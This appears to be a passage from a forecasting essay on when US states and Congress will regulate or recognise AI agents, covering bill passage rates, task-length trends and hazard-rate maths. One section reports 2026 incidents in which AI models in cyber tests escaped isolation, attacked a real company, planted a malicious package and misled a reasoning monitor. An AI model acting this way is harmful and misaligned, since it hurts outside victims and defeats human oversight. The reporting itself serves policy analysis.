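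The share of bills that become law depends on which bills the tracker includes. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, 210 in total. Eleven had become law by October and nine awaited a governor's decision, so the rate was about 5% and would have been under 10% if governors had signed all nine. MultiState's 144 laws include 27 with no mandates, such as one on an AI study task force in Mississippi. Only 28 of the 144 put specific duties on private developers or deployers of AI, and those are the relevant ones for forecasting binding oversight.

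The share of bills that pass also varies by subject. In an earlier count, MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) found that 68 of 301 bills on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) had passed (23%), compared with 13 of 64 on government use of AI (20%) and 9 of 83 on health care (11%). Legislatures passed none of the dozens of "comprehensive" bills against algorithmic discrimination, according to the *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (2025) from NYU's CSMaP.

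A subject usually has many bills, so the chance that at least one becomes law is higher than the 12% rate for a single bill. The Transparency Coalition (2025) tracked nearly 600 AI bills in 45 states and found that 73, again about 12%, had become law. Those laws came from 27 states, so 60% of the states with bills passed at least one. Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws* reports a broader count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, in which roughly 45 states adopted some AI measure in 2025. Deepfake laws show the same effect over several years. Fewer than a quarter of deepfake bills passed in 2025, yet the Institute for Law & AI finds that nearly all states now prohibit intimate deepfakes made without consent.

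If every bill on a subject has the same chance *p* of passing and the bills pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* bills passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten bills at 12% each, that is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or 72%. With 24 bills, it is 95%.

By this formula, at least one of the dozens of bills against algorithmic discrimination was almost certain to pass, but none did. Bills on the same subject tend to fail together because they face the same lobbyists and objections, and because legislators watch what happens in other states. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that a subject has a 50% chance of being politically hopeless, in which case every bill fails, and a 50% chance of being viable, in which case each bill has a 24% chance of passing. The average is still 12% per bill.

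| Bills on the subject | At least one law, if bills are independent | At least one law, if the subject may be hopeless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 47% | 37% |
| 10 | 72% | 47% |
| 24 | 95% | 50% |

In the last column, the chance stays at or below 50% however many bills there are. Before treating twenty new bills on AI agents as twenty separate chances, a forecaster should therefore check whether any legislature has passed a similar bill.

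Duplicate bills, by contrast, make the success rate look too low. New York's 2025 law on the safety of the largest AI models had both an Assembly and a Senate bill number. If a tracker counts each such pair as two bills, a proposal that was certain to pass would show a success rate of 50%.

State passage rates are a poor guide to Congress, where members introduced more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024 and, according to VCU's Wilder School, none became law. Before applying any passage rate to a proposal that is not yet a bill, such as Delaware's draft on AI-managed companies, a forecaster needs to estimate the chance that someone introduces it.

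### Weighting classes that disagree

When classes give different lags, it is better to use each class to estimate the probability that the event happens by a certain date, and then average those probabilities, giving more weight to the classes that resemble the case at hand. Averaging the lags themselves is a mistake. For example, the average of 2 years and 50 years is 26 years, which neither class supports.

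One question from the previous section is whether a US state will start accepting companies with an AI agent as manager before 2036. Quinn reports that the San Francisco shop run by the agent Luna opened in April 2026. If the forecaster counts from then, the deadline comes just under ten years later, so they can check how often a law arrived within ten years in each class.

In very small classes of past cases, the success rate is often 0% or 100%, which nobody should believe as an estimate. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so *k* successes in *n* cases give an estimate of (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The weights below are a judgement, and other people would choose differently.

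| Class | Law within ten years | Estimate | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New kinds of company (LLC, DAO) | 2 of 2 | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| New technologies (powered flight) | 0 of 1 | 33% | 30% | 10% |
| Shreves's three actors, on Shreves's dates | 0 of 3 | 20% | 20% | 4% |

The total is 51.5%. New kinds of company get the most weight because they involve the same type of event, a state statute that creates a business form. These laws also seem to come about in a similar way. Hamilton Brothers wanted the LLC for its own ventures, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investment firm a16z crypto supported Wyoming's 2024 law for blockchain associations. A company that wants to sell AI-managed businesses could support a similar law in Delaware or any other state.

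The 75% is probably too high. Both company forms are in the class because a legislature adopted them, and nobody has counted the business forms that lawyers proposed but no state adopted. Shreves's list has the same fault. Reducing the 75% to 50% lowers the total to 39%. Keeping it at 75% but swapping the weights of the first and last classes gives 35%. The starting estimate is therefore somewhere between a third and a half, and six cases are too few to support a figure as precise as 51.5%.

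Adding more states to the company class would help less than it seems. Utah and New Hampshire both drew on the same model law for DAOs, so their statutes are not fully independent cases.

The weights should also change with the question. For a law that makes an AI system itself a legal person, the company class deserves much less weight. Hamill credits the LLC's early success partly to the absence of organised opposition, whereas Idaho and Utah have already legislated against AI personhood. Utah did so only a year after it gave blockchain-run organisations their own legal form.

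## Choosing the technical and political variables that move the date

Past cases suggest a chance of between a third and a half that an American state will start accepting companies with an AI manager before 2036. That estimate does not account for how good agents are, how many people use them or who sits in Congress. To adjust it, a forecaster needs variables that describe the present case. Each variable needs a specific path to an institution, such as a complaint that reaches a state attorney general, and a measurement that is published repeatedly. The forecaster also needs to predict, before the data come in, whether the variable will hasten or delay each legal response, because an event that hastens a safety rule can easily delay a law that lets agents run companies.

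### The length of task agents complete

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, in human working time, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. It then runs the agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

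A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

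Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, that shift would move the date when agents reach a given horizon by only about four months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of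 AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve, since going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

For institutions, the gap between tests and ordinary work matters more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark trends with figures OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general capability index. If AI's horizon on real work grew at METR's rate, a 33-fold gap would put it about 18 months behind the tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the benchmark trend.

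Other results suggest a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

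As AI agents become able to complete longer tasks, such as a day's work, companies that trust them with those tasks check them less often, and more orders and contracts go through without anybody reading them. That should bring forward companies' own rules on permissions and the first appeals court rulings on whether such contracts bind the user. It does much less to bring forward state oversight or legal personhood, because a benchmark score gives legislators little reason to act.

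### Why exposure to harm predicts better

AI capability and the law have not moved together closely enough to use one to predict when the other will change. On METR's original plot, the length of task that AI agents could complete doubled about every four months, or eightfold in a year, while the number of state AI laws rose by only 45% in 2025. States began to recognise electronic agents in contract law around 2000, when software could do almost nothing on its own.

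The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a better guide. Hadfield credits it with prompting global summits on AI safety, new government safety institutes and a sweeping American executive order. OpenAI had already sold developers access to similar models, so the release mainly changed how many people used such models and how many officials could try them.

Exposure to harm is roughly the number of tasks agents perform, times the chance that a task goes wrong, times the damage when it does. In an invented example, an advanced research agent runs 1,000 tasks a day and 1 in 100 causes harm, while a simple shopping agent places 10 million orders a day and 1 in 100,000 causes harm. The research agent causes 10 harmful events a day and the shopping agent causes 100. The shopping agent's victims are also ordinary customers, who complain to banks, newspapers and representatives. Better models may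 not reduce the number of failures. If the failure rate halves while use grows tenfold, there are five times as many.

Deployment is the part of this product that a forecaster would most like to know, but public data on it are poor. Hadfield notes that the United States has no registration regime specifically for AI, while China registers algorithms and chatbots. The American government therefore cannot look up how many agents are in use. The most useful indicators would be the number of orders and payments that agents make, which retailers and payment networks could publish, and the number of business customers that agent providers report. Companies choose what to disclose, so a sudden rise in a published figure may only reflect a change in disclosure policy.

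Wider deployment should bring all three responses forward, at least at their lower stages. Once agents place many orders, payment companies need common rules, attorneys general receive more complaints, and more disputes reach court. Wider deployment also creates customers and companies that would lose from a strict rule, so it does less to bring forward a power to block agents than a duty to register them.

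### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to check their own records. In September Anthropic published a fuller account that included a fourth incident.

All four happened in cybersecurity exercises that one outside partner had built. Claude models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from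 one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An internal research model eventually realised its target was real and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points, the model usually carried on.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about the newer models' results because those models acted only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation.

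Companies and testers responded within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared on 31 August, and by September the company had tightened its monitoring, set new requirements for outside test partners and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had its own incident, in which agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests in August, added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, and resumed most of its work around 1 October.

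The content of the Illinois law on large AI models, which the governor signed in July, predates the incidents. OpenAI was already citing the bill on 2 June as part of an emerging consensus among states. The incidents are good evidence that harm accelerates self-governance but, so far, weak evidence that it accelerates legislation.

They also show that a simple count of incidents can be unreliable. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the records that contained it. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. A count by month of disclosure would have shown little in spring and a sharp rise in summer. It is better to record when each incident happened, when it became public and how many outsiders it hurt, and to leave recent months open for revision. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance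 Priorities for 2026* mentions two cases in 2025 in which agentic tools wiped entire databases, an earlier kind of harm that may matter more to ordinary businesses.

### Whether people can trace and monitor agents

An incident puts pressure on a particular company only if someone can trace the agent to that company. Anthropic could reconstruct its incidents because it held the transcripts. A retailer with a disputed order usually has no such record, which is why Partnership on AI wants infrastructure for attributing agents' actions and repairing damage.

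Hadfield argues that governments cannot regulate what they cannot see, and compares AI with cars, which each carry a unique identification number. Under a proposal to register large models, business buyers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, as employers check a worker's right to work. The government could then quickly halt a model's deployment by suspending its registration. A similar register of agents would make it much easier for a government to use a power to block them.

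Better identification should therefore bring forward self-governance and state oversight. A forecaster could track the share of agents' orders that carry a signed mandate, and whether any state opens a public register. The effect on legal recognition depends on the stage. A register removes a practical obstacle to suing agents, but if every action can be traced to a solvent company, injured customers can sue the company and have little need for the agent to be a legal person. I expect identification to help laws on AI-managed companies but do little for personhood.

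Monitorability is a separate property, which UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often monitor an agent with a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

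In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But a monitor that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated.

If monitorability keeps falling, outside audits of agents become harder, so the audited stage of self-governance should come later. Legal recognition should come later too, since legislators will hesitate to let software manage a company if nobody can check its conduct. State oversight could come earlier or later. Legislators would have more reason to act, but they couldn't sensibly require monitoring that doesn't work, and might instead limit what agents may access.

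### Windows, shocks and long quiet periods

Political scientists have studied why governments ignore a problem for years and then act on it within months. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone wants them. The political stream includes elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, a short chance to join the three streams.

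The evidence came from 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government between 1976 and 1979, and 23 case studies in health and transport. These show in detail how participants saw events, but they cover only two fields in one country, and an analyst can nearly always find a policy window after a law has passed. The stream of proposals is the most useful part for forecasting because anyone can check whether a draft exists. Delaware has one for AI-managed companies, and Senator Warner's bill is one for standards on delegated authority. Anthropic also engages in some policy entrepreneurship in its incident account, using the incidents to argue for a coordinated approach to pacing the development of advanced AI.

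Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about the shocks. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at about the same time. Birkland used news coverage and congressional records to compare earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that their effects differed a good deal. An organised community of scientists and engineers could use each earthquake to argue for particular policies, while no equivalent community existed for hurricanes.

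The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 is the standard example of a shock that led to a law. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990, 17 months after the spill. The case supports only the narrow claim that a shock can help pass a law that already exists in draft.

The 2026 incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition. They were rare and revealed the possibility of greater harm, and an organised community is ready to use them. But the known victims were few, the companies controlled much of the timing, and no image of the damage compares with oil on a beach. An agent that emptied thousands of bank accounts over a weekend would fit much better. A reasonable test of whether an event has focused attention would be the number of legislative hearings that name it in the following three months.

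Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology. Policy usually stays stable because a small group of specialists and agencies controls an issue and its public image. When the image changes, opponents take the issue to other institutions, attention spreads and policy can change abruptly. Baumgartner and Jones tracked decades of press coverage and congressional hearings on nuclear power. Both had turned critical well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and orders for new reactors had already collapsed. Their later work with James True found the same pattern in American budgets since 1947, with very many small changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would predict.

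Events other than disasters can also trigger laws. A tax ruling set off the rush of LLC statutes in the early 1990s. A forecaster should therefore expect the chance of a law to vary from year to year. An average of 5% a year could mean nine years at 1% and one at 41%.

### The calendar and public opinion

Some opportunities to legislate have known dates. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. Warner's bill will almost certainly lapse, and a question that refers to it by number would then resolve no even if an identical bill passed in March 2027. Delaware's regular session runs from January to the end of June, and the Texas legislature normally meets only in odd-numbered years. International meetings are mainly opportunities for advice and voluntary commitments. Partnership on AI listed India's AI summit, a UN dialogue and the G7 summit among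 those for 2026. A legislative session brings oversight and recognition forward only if a sponsor and a draft are ready, and companies' own rules hardly depend on the legislative calendar.

Gallup's long-running question about the country's most important problem is a better indicator than polls on whether people want AI regulated, because it measures priority. Polls on regulation are easy to find but don't predict much, since someone can favour a rule without it affecting their vote. A rising share of people naming AI as the top problem would bring oversight forward and encourage companies to adopt rules before a legislature does. It would probably delay personhood, which few voters are asking for and some states have already ruled out.

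### What companies ask for

Lobbying can bring the date forward or push it back. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

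OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) takes a similar position but would give the government less power. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but could not approve or block a release. OpenAI does ask for enforceable penalties for companies that break their safety and reporting duties.

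Both companies are pushing for binding federal law and against a blocking power that is easy to use. Their lobbying makes a duty to report or submit to evaluation more likely to arrive soon, and a broad blocking power less likely. The proposals cover the most capable models, not agents specifically, so they should change a forecast about rules for agents only slightly. The relevant lobbyists for legal recognition are companies that hope to sell AI-managed businesses, and they would want it sooner.

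Federal law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports showing who paid them and which subjects they discussed. The reports seldom show what a client wanted a clause to say, so a leaked or published draft is more useful for forecasting than a large spending figure.

### Washington and the states

Congress can also prevent states from acting by passing a law that overrides theirs, which is called preemption. It has been reluctant so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework and asked Congress for a national standard.

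An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept passing AI laws. Illinois, California and New York all did so between July and October 2026. The California and New York laws protect children, a subject the order had exempted from its preemption plan, but the Illinois law covers the largest models, for which federal officials want a single standard. The threat of preemption has had little visible effect on the most active states. Because there is no record of the bills that legislators decided not to write, it is harder to see whether the threat discouraged other states, though it may have.

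OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which states first develop similar laws, and Congress then adopts their common content and preempts state rules on the same risks. The laws of California, New York and Illinois would be a template for federal oversight. A bare moratorium would instead remove state rules without replacing them. A forecaster who sees "preemption" in a headline should therefore check whether the bill contains duties before changing any date. Either kind of bill delays further state oversight, but only one with duties brings binding federal oversight sooner.

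This kind of conflict can lead to some self-governance sooner, since a company that faces many different state rules may adopt one internal standard for the whole country. The conflict should have little effect on AI-managed companies, because states write most company law and OpenAI's plan would preempt only rules on severe risks from advanced models.

States also compete for business, and Delaware earns a large share of its revenue from the companies that register there. If Wyoming or Utah introduced a bill like Delaware's draft, Delaware's legislators would have a reason to hurry. Competition therefore makes limited recognition come sooner. It tends to delay strict oversight in small states, which fear that companies will leave. California has less reason to fear this because its market is too large for most companies to abandon. The simplest indicator of this competition is the number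 of states with a bill copied from another state.

### Regulators' staff and expertise

A legislature can pass a law faster than an agency can hire people to apply it. OpenAI's plan would require evaluations only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. If CAISI then missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty, so a binding duty would have little effect if the agency had too few staff. UK AISI's pause shows that a security problem can halt even an experienced evaluator's riskiest work for weeks.

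More staff, money and access to computing should bring oversight sooner, especially the stage at which an authority stops an agent. Budgets, headcounts and the average time per evaluation are reasonable indicators. Expertise probably also helps an AI-company sandbox, because someone has to assess the applications. But a weak agency does not always delay a law, because legislators who can't rely on experts to judge each case may prefer a simple ban, which takes less skill to write.

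### Effects that run both ways

A serious incident speeds up oversight and delays legal personhood, because victims want somebody to pay and lawmakers will suspect that making the agent a legal person would let its owner escape liability. The exception would be an incident in which nobody could find an owner, or the owner had no money. A register of agents with compulsory insurance would then meet a real need, and some form of legal recognition could come with it. The 2026 incidents don't fall under this exception, since everyone knew which company had built the models.

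It is harder to tell whether voluntary restraint by AI companies brings the date forward or pushes it back. Companies that adopt their own rules can tell a legislature that a law is unnecessary, and Congress passed no AI bills in 2023 and 2024, just after leading developers had made commitments to the White House. That is consistent with commitments delaying law, but Congress passes few bills on any subject. There is clearer evidence that voluntary rules serve as a template for law. Leading developers published safety frameworks before any state required them, and OpenAI now wants Congress to copy that requirement, among others, from state law.

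The effect probably changes over time. While a commitment is new, legislators can wait to see whether it works. Once most large companies comply, a law requires little more of them and binds their less careful rivals, so they have a reason to support it. Legislators would also stop waiting after a visible breach. Forecasters can check for this change by asking whether companies that follow a voluntary rule have begun to ask for it to be made law.

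The variables also overlap. As agents complete longer tasks, they are deployed more widely, which leads to more incidents and then more hearings. A forecaster who raises the probability at every step counts one development four times. It is safer to choose the variable closest to the institution and use the earlier ones to predict it.

In the table, a plus means that a rise in the variable should bring the response forward, a minus means that it should delay the response, and a zero means that the effect is small. The signs are judgements based on the evidence above.

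| Variable | Indicator | Source | Self-governance | State oversight | Legal recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task length | 50% time horizon; results on real work | Kinniment and colleagues; Hong | + | Weak + | + for contracts, 0 for personhood |
| Deployment | Orders and payments made by agents | Retailers, payment networks | + | + | + for contracts |
| Harm | Incidents by date of occurrence; outsiders hurt | Anthropic; UK AISI | + | + | − for personhood |
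| Identification | Share of orders with signed mandates; public registers | Payment networks, state governments | + | + | + for AI-managed companies |
| Monitorability | Share of harmful actions that monitors catch | Taylor and colleagues | + for audits | Unclear | + |
| Focusing events | Hearings that name the event within three months | Legislative records | + | + if a draft exists | − for personhood |
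| Legislative window | Open session with a sponsor and a draft | Legislative calendars | 0 | + | + |
| Public concern | Share of people who name AI as the top problem | Gallup | + | + | − for personhood |
| Company lobbying | Draft bills; quarterly reports | OpenAI; lobbying filings | Unclear | + for reporting duties, − for blocking powers | + for AI-managed companies |
| Federal preemption | Bill texts, votes and lawsuits | Congress, Justice Department | Weak + | − in states; + federally if the bill contains duties | 0 |
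| Competition between states | States with a copied bill | State legislatures | 0 | − in small states | + for AI-managed companies |
| Regulators' capacity | Staff, budget, time per evaluation | CAISI and UK AISI | 0 | + | Weak + |
| Voluntary restraint | Large companies that follow the rule, and whether they want it in law | Company policies and drafts | It is the response | − at first, + later | 0 |

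## Turning rates and drivers into dated probabilities

A plus sign in a table of drivers shows which way a date should move, but not by how many years. To work that out, a forecaster needs the hazard rate, here the yearly rate at which an event occurs among cases where it has not yet occurred. The simplest model keeps this rate constant, so a single number determines the probability that the event will have occurred by any given date.

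### From a rate to a date

Call the rate *h* and cut each year into *n* short, equal slices. If the event has not happened yet, its chance of happening in the next slice is about *h*/*n*, so its chance of not happening is 1 − *h*/*n*. A period of *t* years contains *nt* slices, and the chance of getting through all of them without the event is (1 − *h*/*n*)ⁿᵗ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−*ht*), where exp is the exponential function. The chance that the event has happened within *t* years is everything else:

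P(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*ht*)

If the rate is 0.12 a year and we divide the year into months, the event has a 1% chance of happening each month, and the chance of a year without it is 0.99¹², or 88.6%. The exact formula gives 88.7%.

The median wait is the time at which P(*t*) reaches one half. Then exp(−*ht*) is also one half, so *t* = ln(2)/*h*, or about 0.693/*h*. Doubling the rate halves the median wait. NIST's *Exponential*, a page of its handbook on product reliability, gives the same formulas and lists the average wait as 1/*h*. The average is longer than the median because a few very long waits pull it up.

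A yearly rate is close to the probability of an event within a year only when the rate is small. A rate of 0.05 means a 4.9% chance in a year, but a rate of 0.5 means a 39% chance, and a rate, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1.

Rearranging the formula converts a probability into a rate: *h* = −ln(1 − P)/*t*. Past cases suggested a chance of between a third and a half that a US state would accept companies with an AI manager within about ten years, which corresponds to a rate between 0.041 and 0.069 per year. At a rate of 0.05, the median wait is 13.9 years. Counting from January 2027, the median date is late 2040, and the chance of this happening before 2036 is 36%.

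Under a constant rate, the time already waited also does not change how much longer the wait is likely to be, a property that *Key Functions in Survival Analysis* describes for the risk of death. If no state has acted after ten years, the model still gives a median wait of a further 13.9 years. A forecaster who postpones the median date every year may therefore be applying the model correctly.

### The rate behind a panel's answers

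Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. (Two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, but they were already on release and so did not count.)

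A constant rate of 0.17, or about a 16% chance in any one year, reproduces all three answers.

| Chance | Experts' year | Wait at a rate of 0.17 | Date, counting from 1 June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2028 | 1.7 years | February 2028 |
| 50% | 2030 | 4.1 years | June 2030 |
| 75% | 2034 | 8.2 years | July 2034 |

Under a constant rate, the chance that the event has not yet happened halves each time a period equal to the median wait passes. In the experts' answers, that chance is 100% in mid-2026, 50% in 2030 and 25% in 2034, so it halves about every four years.

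The experts answered in whole years, so their answers give only a range for the rate. Any value from about 0.162 to 0.181 puts the three dates in the years they gave. If they meant the end of each year, the rate would start near 0.11 and then stay between 0.17 and 0.20.

These answers are consistent with a yearly chance of restriction that does not rise as AI improves. That is surprising, because the length of task that agents can complete has been doubling every few months, and more capable models should give governments more reason to step in. If the rate instead started at 0.10 and doubled every three years, the median would still fall in mid-2030, but the 75% date would move from 2034 to 2032. Some researchers include such a rise in their models of AI risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes, for illustration, that the hazard of a catastrophe per unit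 of capability grows ninefold over the period it covers. The experts may think that something offsets the pressure on governments. Some of them argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of state action.

An expert whose forecast implies a flat overall rate may still expect the rate to rise, because uncertainty about the rate can hide an increase. Suppose governments are equally likely to be reluctant, with a constant rate of 0.05 a year, or eager, with a constant rate of 0.35. The average rate today is 0.20. After five years without a restriction, there is an 82% chance that governments are reluctant, and the average has fallen to about 0.10, although neither rate has changed. A forecaster who has this kind of doubt but gives a flat overall rate must therefore expect the rate to rise in at least one of the two cases.

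Research on AI agents faces the same problem. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Ord later concluded from further data that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks can produce this apparent fall even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Zhao's remedy is to run the same task repeatedly and see how often the results agree. Forecasters cannot repeat the years to 2034, so they cannot tell from the panel's medians what the experts believe about the trend.

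### Adding drivers

To include a driver, a forecaster multiplies the rate by a number above 1 if the driver hastens the event, or below 1 if it delays it. Forecasters should estimate these multipliers from data where possible, as political scientists do with event history analysis.

*State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (Berry and Berry, 1990) introduced many political scientists to this method. Berry and Berry wanted to know why American states adopted lotteries when they did. Their data had one row for each of the 48 mainland states in each year from 1964, when New Hampshire adopted the first lottery, to 1986. A state dropped out once it had a lottery, because it could no longer adopt one. That left about 900 state-years, of which 3% contained an adoption. For each state-year, they recorded the state government's finances, income per person, the share of fundamentalist Christians,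 whether one party controlled the government, how close the next election for governor was, and how many neighbouring states already had a lottery. They estimated how each variable changed the chance of adoption in a given year.

Elections and neighbours both mattered a good deal. The table shows their predictions for a state with average finances, income and religious make-up.

| Neighbours with a lottery | Chance in the year after an election | Chance in an election year |
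| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 11.0% |

In an election year, a state with three neighbours that have lotteries is about five times as likely to adopt one as a state with no such neighbours. A state with two such neighbours is seven times as likely to adopt a lottery in an election year as in the year after an election, but with four it is five times as likely. Because a multiplier varies with other conditions, any single figure is an approximation, and a forecaster should take it from the conditions closest to the case being forecast.

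Two of the other results give reason to doubt intuitions about whether a driver makes adoption more or less likely. Berry and Berry expected states under single-party control to adopt more readily, but found the reverse. They also counted their hypothesis about weak finances as confirmed, although the estimated effect was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The lottery results are also of limited use for forecasting a first adoption. Berry and Berry assumed that no state could adopt before New Hampshire did, so their data contain no information on how long the country waited for its first lottery. The first state to adopt also has no earlier adopters among its neighbours to influence it. The multiplier for neighbours applies to forecasts of how AI-managed companies would spread after Delaware or another state had allowed them.

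Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, applied the method to state AI laws, using data from 2017 to 2022. The chance that a state would adopt its first AI law rose each year, so a constant rate would have been wrong. Adoption was less likely when unemployment or inflation was high, and neighbouring states had no clear effect. Their estimates imply that the odds of adoption grew about nineteenfold a year with everything else held fixed. That figure is unsafe to project forwards, because inflation was the same for every state in a given year and six years are too few to separate its effect from that of time.

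The effect of a predictor can also depend on whether the forecast is about a state or a bill. Parinandi and colleagues found that states with larger economies were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws. Kim, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, studied more than 600 state AI bills and found that a bill was less likely to pass in a state with a larger economy. Both findings can be true if states with larger economies introduce many more bills. Kim also found that bills did better when their sponsors were politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. A forecaster can check this alignment as soon as someone introduces a bill.

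### An incident that triples the rate

Suppose the rate for a first state law requiring companies to register their AI agents is 0.10 a year (an invented figure). The median wait is then 6.9 years. Now suppose an agent empties thousands of bank accounts. The forecaster expects the incident to triple the rate for two years, until attention fades and the rate returns to 0.10.

The rate now changes over time, but a series of constant rates can approximate any changing rate, according to NIST's handbook. The forecaster multiplies each constant rate by the years it lasts and adds the results to get the cumulative hazard, *H*. The chance that the event has happened is then 1 − exp(−*H*). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses this formula for the risk of an AI catastrophe, where the rate changes with a model's capability and with progress in safety research.

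In the two years after the incident, the cumulative hazard *H* grows by 0.30 a year and reaches 0.60. The probability that the event has happened reaches 50% when *H* is 0.693, and the remaining 0.093 takes 0.93 years at the old rate of 0.10 a year. The median wait therefore falls from 6.9 years to 2.9.

| | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 5 years | Median wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No incident | 18% | 39% | 6.9 years |
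| Incident triples the rate for 2 years | 45% | 59% | 2.9 years |

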